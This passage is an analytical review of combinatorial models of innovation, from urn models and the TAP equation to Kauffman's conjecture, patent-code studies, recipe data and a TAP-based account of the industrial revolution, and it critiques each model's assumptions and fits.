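In the basic urn, the millionth novelty opens up as many possibilities as the first. In *Time-Dependent Urn Models reproduce the full spectrum of novelties discovery*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024) let the number of copies, ρ, depend on how many draws there have been, and the number of new colours depend on how many colours have already come up.

| Copies per draw | New colours per novelty | Number of different colours drawn |
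|---|---|---|
| Constant | Falls quickly towards zero | Grows as log t |
| Constant | Grows | Grows in step with t |
| Grows | Constant | Stops growing |
| Grows | Grows faster | Grows in step with t or stops, depending on luck |

The first row reproduces Hoppe's urn. In the last row, an early run of familiar colours can add so many copies that no new colour ever appears again. The paper says that this can also happen when the number of copies is constant, but its appendix rules that out. The chance of a novelty then never falls faster than 1/t, and since the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit, another new colour always appears eventually.

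Bellina and colleagues also connect the urn to the TAP equation. They let each novelty add new colours in proportion to the number of combinations, so the number of colours in the urn explodes. Almost every draw then gives a new colour, but only one, so D equals t. The number of colours not yet drawn follows the TAP equation, while the number of discoveries grows at a steady rate, as in the workshop with a fixed number of trials.

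### New pairs of familiar things

The urn model does not represent combinations. Tria and colleagues say that recombination takes place in a "black box" and that they model only its consequences. Di Bona, Bellina and colleagues (2025) add combinations in *The dynamics of higher-order novelties* by also counting as a novelty the first time one item directly follows another. For example, the playlist A, B, A, B, C, A contains three different songs and four different ordered pairs: AB, BA, BC and CA.

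The researchers measured Heaps exponents for single items, pairs and triples in the playlists of 890 Last.fm users, in 19,637 books and in article titles from 19,000 journals. New pairs appeared faster than new items, since every new item also creates a new pair. Surprisingly, sequences with the same exponent for single items could have quite different exponents for pairs, especially among music listeners. For example, two people may discover new songs equally quickly while one plays old favourites in the same order and the other keeps changing the order.

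The basic urn cannot reproduce this difference because, as Di Bona and colleagues calculated, its exponents for pairs and single items become equal in long sequences. They therefore replaced the urn with a network of items, in which a walker moves from one item to the next along links. Each crossing strengthens the link. Reaching an item for the first time adds new items next to it, and crossing a link for the first time adds new links to items already visited. The numbers of new items and new pairs can then grow at different rates.

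For about 92% of the playlists and more than 99% of the books and journals, the best simulation came within 0.1 of both measured exponents. This fit is limited evidence for the model because the researchers adjusted two parameters to match two numbers. They had also measured the exponent for triples and could have tested the model by predicting it without further adjustment, but they limited the model to items and pairs.

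One of their simulations had exponents of 0.56 for items and 0.87 for pairs. If we set the constants in front of both power laws to one, a million steps yield about 2,300 items. These could form more than five million ordered pairs, but the walker has used only about 166,000 of them, or 3%. The share keeps falling because each step can try only one pair.

### Growth per draw and growth per year

No version of the urn can blow up when we measure time in draws, because D can never exceed t. The TAP equation has no such limit, because one time step can produce any number of new items. If we measure time in years instead, the number of draws per year can change. For example, if draws double every ten years and the Heaps exponent is 0.5, novelties double every twenty years. Novelties could blow up at some date only if the number of draws did too.

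In *The gold-rush effect*, Bellina, Di Bona and colleagues (2026) attribute faster growth to an influx of people. In their model, each explorer makes a fixed number of draws a year, and novelties attract more explorers. The table, calculated from their equations, shows that the result depends on how the number of explorers rises with D.

| Explorers grow in proportion to | If D grows as t | If D grows as √t |
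|---|---|---|
| (constant) | linear | square root of time |
| D | exponential | linear |
| D² | blow-up | exponential |
| D³ | blow-up | blow-up |

In the second row, every novelty attracts the same number of newcomers. Growth in this case is faster than linear only if the Heaps exponent is above 0.5, though Bellina and colleagues describe it as faster than linear even when the exponent is below 1. The exponent for the pooled English books is 0.45, which would be too low.

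They compared the model with 1.4 million European patents and 7 million papers in mathematics, physics and astronomy from 1980 to 2020. Yearly output and the number of active people both rose roughly exponentially, while output per active person stayed about the same. They conclude that output accelerated because more people were active, not because individuals worked faster.

The conclusion is plausible, but the measure favours it. An active person is someone with at least one patent or paper that year, so the average can't fall below one. The researchers also counted only the first-named inventor or author, so if teams grew, the extra work per paper would not show up. Still, the data make it unlikely that first authors became much more prolific.

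It is harder to tell whether novelties attracted the newcomers. The total number of authors rose almost in proportion to the number of new keyword combinations, with 0.89 authors per combination. But newcomers also write papers with new combinations, and two running totals that keep rising often look proportional.

The paper's simple formula for exponential growth also assumes that nearly every paper is a novelty. With the fitted values, it implies that output doubles every four and a half years, while the fitted link between authors and output implies a doubling time of about 15 years over the same period. The two differ mainly because only about a quarter of papers contained a new keyword combination. The full simulation does not assume that nearly every paper is a novelty, and it follows the data much more closely.

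Bellina and colleagues also describe a case in which the number of explorers grows exponentially with D and the model blows up at a finite date. This conflicts with their definition of an explorer as someone who has made at least one draw. That definition means the number of newcomers can't exceed the number of draws, so yearly draws are at most proportional to the total so far, and the total grows at most exponentially. A blow-up would require people to speed up discovery before making a single draw. Because each person's pace is fixed, it would also require infinitely many people.

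## Kauffman's conjecture that biospheres and economies expand as fast as they sustainably can

The urn models don't specify how fast discovery should proceed in calendar time, but Kauffman has proposed a general rule. In *The Nonergodic Universe* he conjectures that any biosphere expands its adjacent possible "on average, as rapidly as it can" without destroying itself, and he suspects that something similar is true of economies. He was still "very unsure" about the conjecture when he restated it as a candidate law in *What's Your Law?* (Kauffman, 2004).

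The words "on average" allow for mass extinctions, so diversity can fall for a long time without refuting the conjecture. Kauffman accepts that meteorites caused some of these extinctions, but thinks that ecosystems also collapse from within, when the loss of one species leads to the loss of others. The size of the planet also limits diversity, because every species needs at least one living member and every member takes up room.

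### How diversity could speed itself up and destroy itself

Kauffman's mechanism starts with a new molecule entering a cell. It could react with any of the cell's small molecules, but most of these reactions hardly happen unless a protein catalyses them (speeds them up). The average number of new reactions is the number of small molecules times the number of kinds of protein times the chance that a given protein catalyses a given reaction. Kauffman puts that chance at about one in a billion. In *Candidate Laws for the Coconstruction of a Biosphere*, another chapter of *Investigations*, he says the bacterium *E. coli* has about 1,000 small molecules and 3,000 protein-coding genes. These figures give an average of 0.003 new reactions, so the new molecule almost never sets one off.

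If the average were well above one, each new molecule would lead to several more, and the number of kinds would grow explosively. Kauffman calls such a system supracritical. In his thought experiment, someone puts two of every species into a blender. The mixture would contain hundreds of trillions of kinds of protein. Even if the chance that a given protein catalyzes a given reaction were one in a trillion, each possible reaction would have hundreds of catalysts. Life avoids this explosion because cell membranes keep most molecules apart.

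A supracritical cell would soon poison itself. Kauffman thinks the same danger limits communities of microbes. If a community becomes too diverse, its new molecules kill some of its species and diversity falls. Mutation and arriving species then raise it again. He therefore expects communities to stay near the supracritical threshold, producing novelty about as fast as they can survive it.

Kauffman and Roli later added catalysis to the TAP equation by giving every molecule a fixed chance of catalysing each reaction. As the number of kinds of molecule rises, a set of molecules that catalyse one another's formation becomes certain to appear. The model includes the resulting acceleration but omits the poisoning that should restrain it.

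Natural selection sets a second limit because it needs time to weed out harmful changes. Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster showed that a population that mutates too quickly loses good genes faster than selection can preserve them. Viruses mutate at close to this limit, as the conjecture predicts, but bacteria stay far below it. Kauffman says nobody knows why, and suggests that faster mutation might push bacterial communities over the chemical threshold. That may be right, but the conjecture becomes very hard to refute if another limit can always explain why a population stays below this one.

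### The "fourth law"

In *Investigations*, Kauffman hoped that the conjecture would prove to be a fourth law of thermodynamics. *Is There a Fourth Law for Non-Ergodic Systems That Do Work* (Kauffman 2022) uses the same name for a different proposal. It compares the number of things that could have come into existence by a given time with the number that did, and proposes that both numbers and their ratio, R, tend to increase. This version omits the maximum speed, so evidence for it is not evidence for the original conjecture.

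Kauffman calculates the possible total by running the TAP equation with α = 1, and the actual total by running it with a lower α. This makes R rise almost regardless of what happens in the world. If both runs start with ten items, then after two steps the possible total is about 10^311, while the actual total, with α = 0.01, is 10.2.

His biological evidence has a similar weakness. There are about 10^2,600 possible proteins of 2,000 amino acids, and he cites an estimate that life has produced perhaps 10^60 proteins. He concludes that the biosphere occupies a tiny and shrinking share of its possibilities, and that entropy (roughly, disorder) has decreased, contrary to the second law of thermodynamics. But 10^60 chains of this length assembled at random would occupy an equally tiny share. The second law also allows order to increase on Earth, because the planet receives sunlight and sends entropy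 into space as heat. Kauffman also states that R and 1/R can both increase, which is impossible for a number and its reciprocal.

Kauffman also writes that the TAP equation roughly fits the number of kinds of molecule over 13.8 billion years, species over 4 billion years and technologies over 2.6 million years. He means that each record starts slowly and ends steeply. He gives no fitted success rates and does not compare predicted totals with recorded ones. He also lets M stand for either the number of items or the number of parts in the most complex item, which gives the equation two chances to fit. Many other equations would pass such a loose test. He does acknowledge that the equation omits interactions between items, an important omission because real species and goods create niches for one another and drive one another out.

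In *Biocosmology*, Cortês and colleagues calculate more specifically how many kinds of molecule life could have produced in its first 200 million years, up to the appearance of RNA. They start with six items, representing the six chemical elements that make up most biological molecules. They set α = 0.1 and μ = 0.0001, divide the success rate by 250 for each extra component, and treat a step as roughly 100,000 years.

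Their total reaches 10^240 just before the numbers become too large for the computer to handle. They calculate the next step by hand and get 10^(10^237). This exceeds e^(10^124), their figure for the number of possible states of the universe without life, and they conclude that life may hold most of the universe's information. One step earlier, the total was far too small to support that conclusion. With these values, the blow-up comes after about 930 steps, or 93 million years, less than halfway through the period.

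Cortês and colleagues warn that other values give much larger or smaller totals, and that words such as "entropy" may be only metaphors when applied to life. Kauffman's 2022 paper nevertheless treats 10^(10^237) as evidence that the biosphere's possibilities have expanded enormously. This is circular, because the number comes from an equation that assumes such an expansion.

### Counting what nobody can list

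This counting is hard to reconcile with Kauffman's other claim, that nobody can list a biosphere's possibilities in advance because nobody can foresee every use of its parts. Devereaux, Koppl and Kauffman (2023), in *Creative evolution in economics*, give the example of a screwdriver, which can also be used to stir paint, smash a window or conduct a marching band.

One objection is that physics already provides a complete list, since the positions and speeds of all the atoms cover everything that could happen. In his 2003 talk, Kauffman replies that we could not learn about wings or hearing from such a list. Bugbee, in *The Consequences of Metaphysics*, uses Charles Peirce's philosophy of continuity to argue that Kauffman's case does not succeed.

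If Kauffman is right, it is unclear what the TAP equation counts. Devereaux and colleagues answer that the equation can describe the growth of the whole system, but not which plans will succeed or which technologies will result. Similarly, an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. Cortês and colleagues also use the equation to describe an overall pattern, without deriving that pattern from laws of biology.

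This answer removes the contradiction but weakens the equation as a forecast. The insurer has records of past fires and good reason to expect a similar rate next year. But if nobody can foresee the uses of things, nobody can know that future combinations will succeed as often as past ones did. It is also unclear what to count, because a screwdriver used to stir paint has gained a use but is still one item. The equation suits molecules better, since chemists can tell when they have made a new one. Kauffman can count possible proteins for the same reason, even though he cannot list what they might do.

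The conjecture itself faces a similar difficulty, because a law usually relates quantities that we can name beforehand. In *Prolegomenon to a General Biology* (2000), the opening chapter of *Investigations*, Kauffman accepts that no general law can cover every system that exchanges energy with its surroundings, because a computer is such a system and the only way to find out what most programs will do is to run them. He hopes that self-building systems such as biospheres are an exception. In the 2003 talk he admitted that he did not know how to build a theory without knowing its variables in advance.

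### Whether anyone could measure the limit

Testing the conjecture requires a measure of the sustainable rate of expansion that does not depend on the actual rate. Otherwise, the conjecture is trivially true, because any rate a biosphere reached would count as the fastest it could sustain. In a contribution to Edge's *What Do You Believe Is True Even Though You Cannot Prove It?* (2005), Kauffman gives as a partial criterion that expansion should roughly preserve existing diversity. This could identify an expansion that was too fast, but it could not show that an expansion that preserved diversity was the fastest possible.

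The chemical threshold is more promising. Kauffman proposes adding species to a community of microbes and measuring how many kinds of small molecule it produces. A sudden jump would be evidence of a threshold. If natural communities were far below it, that would count against the conjecture. Kauffman and a colleague once designed a version with mosses but did not run it.

Without such an experiment, estimates of the threshold are almost useless. Suppose that every species resembles *E. coli* and has its own 3,000 proteins, and that all their molecules mix freely. The table shows how many species it would take for each new molecule to cause one new reaction on average.

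| Chance that a protein catalyses a reaction | Species share the same 1,000 small molecules | Each species has its own 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| One in a billion | 333 | 18 |
| One in a trillion | 333,000 | 577 |

Kauffman uses both chances in his own calculations. Real molecules do not mix freely, and accounting for this would raise all four numbers. A spoonful of soil can contain thousands of microbial species, and we cannot tell from these estimates whether the soil is above or below the threshold.

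### Saturation and acceleration in the fossil record

Fossils might at least show whether diversity runs into limits. *Diversity partitioning in Phanerozoic benthic marine communities* examines animals that lived on the sea floor over roughly the past 540 million years. Local diversity rose together with the diversity of the wider rock formation, whereas it would have levelled off while the wider diversity kept rising if local habitats had filled up. Both have increased since the late Mesozoic, the later part of the age of dinosaurs, with no obvious ceiling.

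*Unravelling the drivers of marine biodiversity across the Phanerozoic* reaches the opposite conclusion, that over millions of years diversity stays close to a limit set by the environment. Its simulations link climate to the number of species the oceans can support. They reproduce the main trends in marine diversity without modelling mass extinctions directly, and the large increase between the Jurassic and the Cretaceous without any biological innovation. But the simulated diversity flattens at the end of the Cretaceous, 66 million years ago, while the fossil index continues to rise. Either the model leaves out something important or the recent rise is partly an illusion, because younger rocks preserve more fossils and researchers have sampled them better.

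*The main stage of recovery after the end-Permian mass extinction* reports that bivalves, gastropods and brachiopods increased suddenly in the Middle Triassic, several million years after the extinction, and then levelled off. We would expect this pattern, which the study calls hyperbolic-damped, if new species created openings for others until space or resources ran short. Several other groups do not clearly fit this pattern.

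None of these patterns tests Kauffman's claim about speed. If diversity levels off, his defenders can say that it has reached the limit, and if it accelerates, that the limit is rising. They can attribute the slow start of the Triassic recovery to harsh conditions that made faster growth unsustainable. Fossil counts also don't measure how many species could have evolved next. Evidence against the conjecture would have to show that diversity stayed well below an independently estimated limit for millions of years, with no disaster to hold it back.

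### What would count against it in an economy

Kauffman argues that the need for profit limits how fast an economy expands. Firms introduce new products because they expect to make money. If products became obsolete too quickly for anyone to earn a living from them, innovating firms would go broke and innovation would slow. He concludes that we enter the technological adjacent possible only as fast as we can make a living by doing so, and he thinks it plausible that the pace settles at the highest sustainable rate.

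The first conclusion is reasonable, at least for commercial inventions, which can be possible without coming into general use. Devereaux and colleagues give the example of Bell Labs' picturephone, an early video telephone. Forecasters expected 50,000 subscribers by 1975 and a million by 1980, but the service peaked at about 100 in 1973 and had nine by 1977.

The second conclusion does not follow, because a firm considers its own profits, not the pace that the whole economy could sustain. It may abandon a useful invention because rivals would copy it, or rush out a product that ruins other firms without adding much. The overall pace could therefore be below the sustainable maximum or, for a while, above it.

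A large and lasting increase in public research funding could test the conjecture. If new products then appeared faster for decades, with no rise in business failures and no loss of existing variety, the economy had probably been innovating more slowly than it could sustain. A defender could reply that the funding had raised the sustainable rate. To rule that out, economists would have to estimate that rate before the increase, perhaps from how long firms need to recover the cost of a new product.

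## What patents, recipes and software show about invention by combination

Patents allow a more direct test of combinatorial models than fossils do, because patent offices label each invention with the technologies that make it new. If each label stands for a component, we can count the components and see how often inventors combine them. Youn, Strumsky and colleagues did this in *Invention as a combinatorial process* (2015), using US patents from 1790 to 2010. Their counts suggest that most inventions recombine existing technologies, but show no sign of the faster-than-exponential growth that the TAP equation predicts once the plateau ends.

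### How a patent gets its codes

A US patent can cover only one invention, made up of closely related parts. Nobody can patent a whole aeroplane, and the Wright brothers' 1906 patent for a "flying machine" covers a way of controlling one. A patent examiner gives each invention one or more technology codes, which describe only what is new about it, so a patent for a better bicycle brake would not need a code for wheels.

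In the system that Youn and colleagues used, each code consists of a broad class and a subclass. In code 505/160, for example, 505 stands for superconductor technology and 160 for its use in measuring or testing above 30 kelvin. The system had 474 classes and about 161,000 codes. When no existing code describes what is new, the patent office can create one. It then adds the new code to older patents that used the same technology, so that examiners can find them.

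### New combinations and reused ones

Youn and colleagues treat a patent's complete list of codes as its combination. Suppose one patent has code A, two have A and B, one has C, D and E, and one has only E. These five patents contain five codes and four combinations, because a code on its own also counts as a combination.

About 77% of the patents had at least two codes. Nearly half had a single code in the nineteenth century, but only about 12% did by the end of the period. Patents, codes and combinations all grew exponentially until about 1870. After that, new codes appeared much more slowly, while patents and combinations kept growing together. Throughout the period, about 60% of patents introduced a new combination and 40% reused an old one.

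Inventors are far from running out of combinations. At this rate, 10 million patents would contain about six million combinations, while 161,000 codes can form about 13 billion pairs and 700 trillion triples. Even if every combination were a pair, inventors would have used only about one possible pair in 2,000. Youn and colleagues conclude that invention can continue with very few new codes, though they acknowledge that many of the unused combinations would be useless, such as an espresso-making toothbrush.

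The 40% that reuse a combination show that inventors do not choose at random, since random choices among so many possibilities would almost never repeat. Inventors use a few codes and combinations very often and most of them rarely. The TAP equation gives combinations of the same size equal odds, which may be adequate for an average but is a poor description of how people search.

Old codes also remain in use. Patents applied for after 2000 use 89% of all codes, and only 1% of codes ever went unused for more than seven years. This seems to contradict the strong ageing that prevents a blow-up in the model by Solé and colleagues. However, the patent office abolishes and merges codes, so a list of current codes may leave out technologies that became obsolete.

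Youn and colleagues did not measure the value of new or reused combinations, so their suggestion that invention may have been nearly optimal does not follow from the steady split between the two. The split may also hide a change in how novel the new combinations are. If earlier patents have paired A with B, A with C, and B with C, the first patent with all three codes still counts as a new combination. As patents list more codes, a list can more easily be new without containing a new pair.

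### When a list of codes is not a combination

A patent can have several codes even if its inventor did not combine several technologies. The clearest example comes from the Cooperative Patent Classification, which the US and European patent offices launched in 2013 to replace systems including the one Youn and colleagues used. *Classification as Search Infrastructure* (2026) describes the system's special codes for technologies that limit climate change. Patents in fields such as energy and transport can have these codes in addition to their ordinary ones. A patent for a solar panel can therefore have an energy code and a climate code, which look like two components but describe the same panel.

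Closely related subclasses cause a similar problem. The patent for recombinant DNA, widely regarded as a breakthrough, has 24 codes, 20 of them from one class. Youn and colleagues call a combination narrow if all its codes come from one class. About half of multi-code patents were narrow before 1930. The share was about 30% in the decades after the Second World War and had returned to about half by 2010. If we counted only combinations across classes, recombination would still be common, but much less common than the 77% figure suggests.

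Patent offices design their codes to help examiners search, not to identify the building blocks of technology. *Long-run dynamics of the U.S. patent classification system* (Lafond and Kim, 2017) describes a subclass for dispensing liquids containing both a water pistol and a holy water dispenser. Nineteenth-century officials also split classes partly to share work fairly among examiners. More recently, the U.S. office divided its huge organic chemistry class because parts of it had become too hard to search.

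Adding new codes to old patents also distorts the dates when technologies seem to first appear. The US office created its nanotechnology class in 2004 and then added older patents to it. The earliest of these dates from 1975, 1978 or 1986, depending on the data. A researcher who dates each class by its earliest patent would therefore place the arrival of nanotechnology 18 to 29 years before the class existed. This method also undercounts new technologies in recent years, because the office has not yet created all the classes it will eventually apply to recent patents.

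Lafond and Kim measured this distortion by using old manuals and reports to find how many classes existed at the time. That number grew at a roughly constant rate of about 2.4 classes a year. When they instead dated today's classes by their earliest patents, most seemed to arrive in the nineteenth century, and growth then slowed. By the time of the study, 40% of the patents granted in 1976 had been moved to a different main class.

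This casts doubt on the sharp slowdown in new codes after 1870, since Youn and colleagues also dated codes by the patents that now carry them. It does not show that the slowdown is an illusion, because Lafond and Kim counted only the few hundred main classes. Historical figures for the much more numerous subclasses are hard to collect. The newer classification should make this easier in future, since its official notices record when codes are added, deleted or revised.

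### Whether new combinations matter

Youn and colleagues say that their results are "silent on the quality of invention". They count a new combination once, whether it starts an industry or is never used. *Which Discoveries Are Paradigm Shifting?* (2026) addresses this by measuring novelty and impact separately. It sorts patents into originations (which need a new technological area), combinations (which pair existing areas for the first time) and refinements (which do neither). It then uses later patents to judge each invention's influence.

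The evidence on whether new combinations have more impact is mixed. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) describes an influential 2001 study by Fleming, who measured how familiar inventors were with the combinations they used. Unfamiliar combinations received fewer citations on average, but their citation counts varied more. We would expect this if unfamiliar combinations usually lead nowhere but occasionally lead to something important.

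*Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* (2025) reviews less favourable results. Kaplan and Vakili examined the text of 2,384 nanotechnology patents and found that those that started new topics came more often from searches within one field than from combinations of distant fields. Fontana and colleagues tested two measures of unusual combination on 230,000 physics papers. Both were closely related to how interdisciplinary a paper was, but not to whether it was recognised as a breakthrough, for instance with a Nobel Prize. *Exploring Novelty Differences between Industry and Academia* (2026) similarly criticises patent codes as too broad to measure novelty well.

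These results are compatible with the idea that inventions are combinations. A breakthrough within one field can still combine existing parts, and codes may be too coarse to distinguish them. But the results make it risky to treat every new combination as an equal step forward.

Yousef, Ye and Cheng (2026), in *Learning and Predicting Patent Technology Reuse Trajectories from Emergence-Time Signals*, followed 201,710 pairs of codes in US patents from 2002 to 2022, starting when each pair first appeared together, and grouped them by how their reuse developed over time. Seven facts about a pair's first year predicted its group with a score of 0.914, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The year the pair appeared alone gave a score of 0.874, which the researchers attribute mainly to changes in what people were patenting.

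These data include only pairs that inventors reused at least 20 times, so we cannot use them to measure how often a new combination succeeds. To estimate a success rate for the TAP equation, we would also need the pairs that inventors rarely or never reused, and pairs they tried but did not patent.

### How many recipes a kitchen can make

Cookbooks avoid some of these problems because a recipe lists all its ingredients. Fink, Reeves and colleagues (2017), in *Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation*, studied 56,498 recipes made from 381 ingredients, 1,158 software products made from 993 development tools, and English words made from letters. For each set, they measured how many products someone could make as they acquired more components.

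A kitchen with a third of the ingredients can make only 597 of the recipes, or about 1%, because a cook needs every ingredient in a recipe. With a random third of the ingredients, the chance of being able to make a recipe is one in three if it needs one ingredient, about one in nine if it needs two and roughly one in 6,600 if it needs eight. The recipes a small kitchen can make are therefore mostly simple, and each new ingredient tends to add more recipes than the one before.

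Which ingredient is most useful also depends on what else is in the kitchen. Cayenne appears in 7,950 recipes and cocoa in only 4,801, but the cayenne recipes are more complex, so the smaller kitchen can make only about 40 of them, compared with about 86 cocoa recipes. Such reversals are rare for letters and common for software tools. A tool that seems useless to a new firm may become valuable once the firm has acquired others, which could look like luck to anyone who did not expect it.

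Fink and Reeves (2019), in *How much can we influence the rate of innovation?*, proved that if people acquire components in random order, the share of component sets of a given size that make products stays the same, on average, as the stock grows. This is the fixed success rate that produces the explosion in the TAP equation. But the result is an average over all possible orders, and people do not acquire components at random. Someone who has the letters A to E can make 28 English words. Adding F brings the total to 46, while adding L instead brings it to 82. If people acquire the most useful components first, the success rate starts high and falls.

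The rule also lets Fink and Reeves forecast how many products will become possible to make. From the 2,800 words that use only the letters A to Q, they predict 29,809 words for the whole alphabet. The actual total is 39,915, so the forecast is about 25% too low. They report an error of 2.8% because they compare the logarithms of the two numbers. An error of 25% is still a respectable result for a method that uses no information about the other nine letters.

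In these studies, the number of products rises steeply with the number of components, but there is no feedback from products to components. A finished recipe does not become an ingredient, so growth stops once the kitchen has all 381 ingredients. Fink and Teimouri (2019) added feedback in *The mathematical structure of innovation* by letting a combination become a single component, which they compare to gluing Lego bricks together. Gluing wheels to axles lets a child build more toys from a random scoop of pieces, but if the child glues too many bricks together, the pieces often will not fit the toy.

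The study tested every combination of up to five components that appeared in at least one word, recipe or drug therapy. A combination counted as helpful if turning it into a single component increased the average number of products that someone could make from the same number of randomly chosen components.

| Products | Combinations tested | Helpful combinations | Share that helped |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
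| English words | 128,413 | 4,426 | 3.4% |
| Recipes | 65,157,341 | 9,839 | 0.015% |
| Drug therapies | 3,130 | 1,381 | 44% |

Between 97% and 99% of the helpful combinations were complete products. Fink and Teimouri take this as strong support for the idea that technologies grow out of earlier technologies. But part of the result is built into the measure, because a complete product that becomes a component immediately counts as a product that can be made from one component. In their example, turning "ad" into a component more than triples the average number of words from a single draw, but the new words are only "ad", "add" and "dad", which use the same two letters. Nobody invented these words that way either, so the result is better evidence about how reuse could help than about how inventions actually arose.

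Repeating the process 20 times, each time with the most helpful pair, increased the number of makeable products two- to 28-fold. Reuse can therefore be powerful when people choose components carefully, whereas the TAP equation makes every new item a component.

### Patents grow exponentially, but codes do not

The remaining question is how fast all this recombination makes the number of inventions grow. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* finds that the number of US patents grew roughly exponentially from about 1860, while the number of codes grew in a straight line until about 1980. It explains the difference with a version of the TAP equation in which codes are the components and patents are the results. If T is the number of codes and P is the number of patents, the number of new patents for each new code is

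dP/dT = α × T + α² × C(T, 2) + α³ × C(T, 3) + … = (1 + α)^T − 1

With the fitted α of about 0.000042, the number of patents per new code doubles roughly every 16,600 codes. Since codes arrive at a steady rate, patents grow exponentially over time.

The same kind of sum makes the TAP equation explode. In this model, however, more codes lead to more patents but patents never become new codes, so the number of patents could become infinite only if the number of codes did so first. The model therefore does not blow up, even without assuming that old inventions age.

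The good fit is weak evidence for this explanation. The model takes the steady arrival of codes from the data without explaining it. Any quantity that grows exponentially over time will also grow exponentially when plotted against one that grows linearly, so the same equation would fit many things that have nothing to do with combining codes.

A better test is the number of codes the equation predicts for each patent. The α × T term represents patents with a single code, so we can calculate their predicted share of new patents.

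| Codes in existence | New patents per new code | Share of new patents with one code |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50,000 | 7 | 29% |
| 100,000 | 64 | 6.5% |
| 150,000 | 530 | 1.2% |
| 160,586 (in 2020) | 821 | 0.8% |

The model correctly predicts that single-code patents become less common, but it greatly overstates the decline. Youn and colleagues found a recent share of about 12%, some 15 times what the model predicts. The model could still describe the general trend, but its success rates for combinations of different sizes cannot be right.

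The two studies also differ on when the codes were introduced. Youn and colleagues say there were already about 150,000 by the late nineteenth century. If the number instead rose linearly from 1800 to 1980 and ended below 161,000, there could have been only about 80,000 in 1890. In both accounts, the number of codes grew more slowly than exponentially for most of the twentieth century, which is the opposite of what the TAP equation predicts if codes are the components. Patents, which could also be treated as the components, have grown roughly exponentially. Solé and colleagues estimated faster growth after 1980, but changes in patent policy may explain it.

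The steady flow of new combinations is not evidence for an explosion. Each patent can add at most one new combination, so the number of combinations can grow faster than exponentially for long only if the number of patents does too. The patent record also cannot rule out a future explosion, because the TAP equation can produce a long period of nearly exponential growth first. Patent examiners can process only so many applications a year, so an explosion of inventions might first appear as a longer queue of applications.

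## The industrial revolution as a delayed combinatorial explosion

Patent records begin when the industrial revolution was already under way, so they cannot show whether combination caused it. Koppl and colleagues argue that it did. For most of history, they write, world output per person stayed between about $450 and $700 a year in 1990 prices, then reached about $870 by 1870 and more than $7,600 by 2008. They think the TAP equation can explain both the long flat stretch and the steep rise without any change in how people invent.

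### One process and no special cause

In this account, people either modify one good or combine several. American axe-makers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries reshaped an existing tool, while the inventors of the aeroplane combined a glider with an engine. Koppl and colleagues trace the process back about 300,000 years, to the first tools made from a handle, a stone and a binding.

In the model, a new good lasts only if it is worth more than whatever its makers could have produced instead, so every lasting addition raises output. For thousands of years, the extra output mostly supported a larger population, and income per person barely rose. Eventually the variety of goods grew too fast for population to keep up, and incomes rose.

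Koppl and colleagues call their explanation "deflationary" because it requires no special cause. Other scholars have credited Calvinism, the institutions that followed England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, or a new respect for commerce. If the TAP equation is right, takeoff could have happened at another time or place, and its arrival in England around 1800 was largely an accident. In *Explaining Technology* (2023), Koppl, Cazzolla Gatti and colleagues develop the argument at book length and call the industrial revolution inevitable. The random version of the model supports that claim only if the stock of technologies never dies out. Even if takeoff was inevitable, its timing and location still need to be explained.

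### Fitting two thousand years of output

The 2018 paper compares the model with estimates of world output from AD 1 to 2015. It calculates output, Y, from a standard production function:

Y = M × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

K is capital, such as machines and buildings, and L is the number of workers, which the paper sets equal to the population. Doubling the number of types of goods doubles the output from the same capital and labour. In each step, people turn 25% of output into new capital, and 6% of the old capital wears out.

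The number of kinds of goods grows according to the TAP equation, without losses. The success rate for a set of i goods is P ÷ (6i)², with P about 0.0006, and sets of more than four goods never succeed. The model starts in AD 1 with either 50 or 88 kinds of goods. The table shows what the published values imply when it starts with 50.

| Goods in the set | Successes per million sets per step | New goods in the first step |
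|---|---:|---:|
| One | 17 | 0.001 |
| Two | 4.2 | 0.005 |
| Three | 1.9 | 0.036 |
| Four | 1.0 | 0.240 |

The resulting curve roughly follows estimates of world output, and the 2023 book calls the good fit strong evidence for the theory. In *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps*, Diamond (2026) argues that the fit is just curve-fitting, with fixed parameters chosen to produce the shape they are supposed to explain, and the details mostly support him.

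The model takes population from historical estimates, so the equation has to account only for the rise in output per person. Between AD 1 and 2008, output per person rose 11- to 17-fold, while population rose about 40-fold.

The number of goods is also far too low to take literally. Steel and colleagues suggest that Mesopotamia alone had perhaps thousands of kinds of tool 3,000 years before the model starts. With 1,000 goods, the published success rates would give about 43,000 new ones in the first step. Dividing P by about 8,000 would restore the curve's original shape, with 20 times as many goods at every date. We cannot use output data to distinguish between these versions, so the value of 0.0006 is not evidence of how hard it is to invent something.

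The cap of four components also matters here, although it made little difference in the example that Steel and colleagues simulated. In that example, each extra component made success a hundred times less likely, whereas here the success rate falls only with the square of the number of components. Allowing sets of five would multiply the number of new goods in the first step by six, and with no cap, 50 goods would yield about 30 million new ones in that step. Diamond is therefore right to suspect that the long flat stretch depends on the cap. His objection that even a pencil has five basic components is less convincing, because a pencil-maker can first fix the eraser into its metal band and then use the two as a single component.

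Koppl and colleagues do not say how long a step lasts. With their published values, the explosion comes after about 65 steps if the economy starts with 50 goods, and after about 15 if it starts with 88. To match the historical timing, a step would have to last about 30 years in the first case and more than a century in the second. But the model's saving rate of 25% and depreciation rate of 6% are typical of a single year. With yearly steps and 50 initial goods, P would have to be about 0.00002 to produce the same delay.

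Even with that correction, the model implies too few kinds of good in the modern economy. Rearranging the production function shows that output per person equals M^1.5 × √(K ÷ Y). Matching output per person in 2008 then requires only about 400 to 500 kinds of good in the entire world economy, whichever starting number we use.

We can also use this to estimate how close the model is to its blow-up. Sets of four supply most of the new goods, so variety grows at a rate roughly proportional to M⁴. In continuous time, M is then inversely proportional to the cube root of the time remaining. A ninefold rise from 50 to 450 goods by 2008 leaves about three years before the blow-up, and a fivefold rise from 88 leaves about 15. A curve that matches output in both AD 1 and 2008 should therefore have blown up in about 2011 or 2023, but world output did not.

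### Whether bad institutions only cause delay

Diamond's larger complaint is that the theory gives institutions and entrepreneurs almost no role. Koppl and colleagues anticipate part of this. They retell a Roman story about a craftsman who showed the emperor a cup of unbreakable glass. After confirming that nobody else knew the secret, the emperor had him killed, because the invention would have made gold worthless. They argue that such "grabbing" only delays takeoff.

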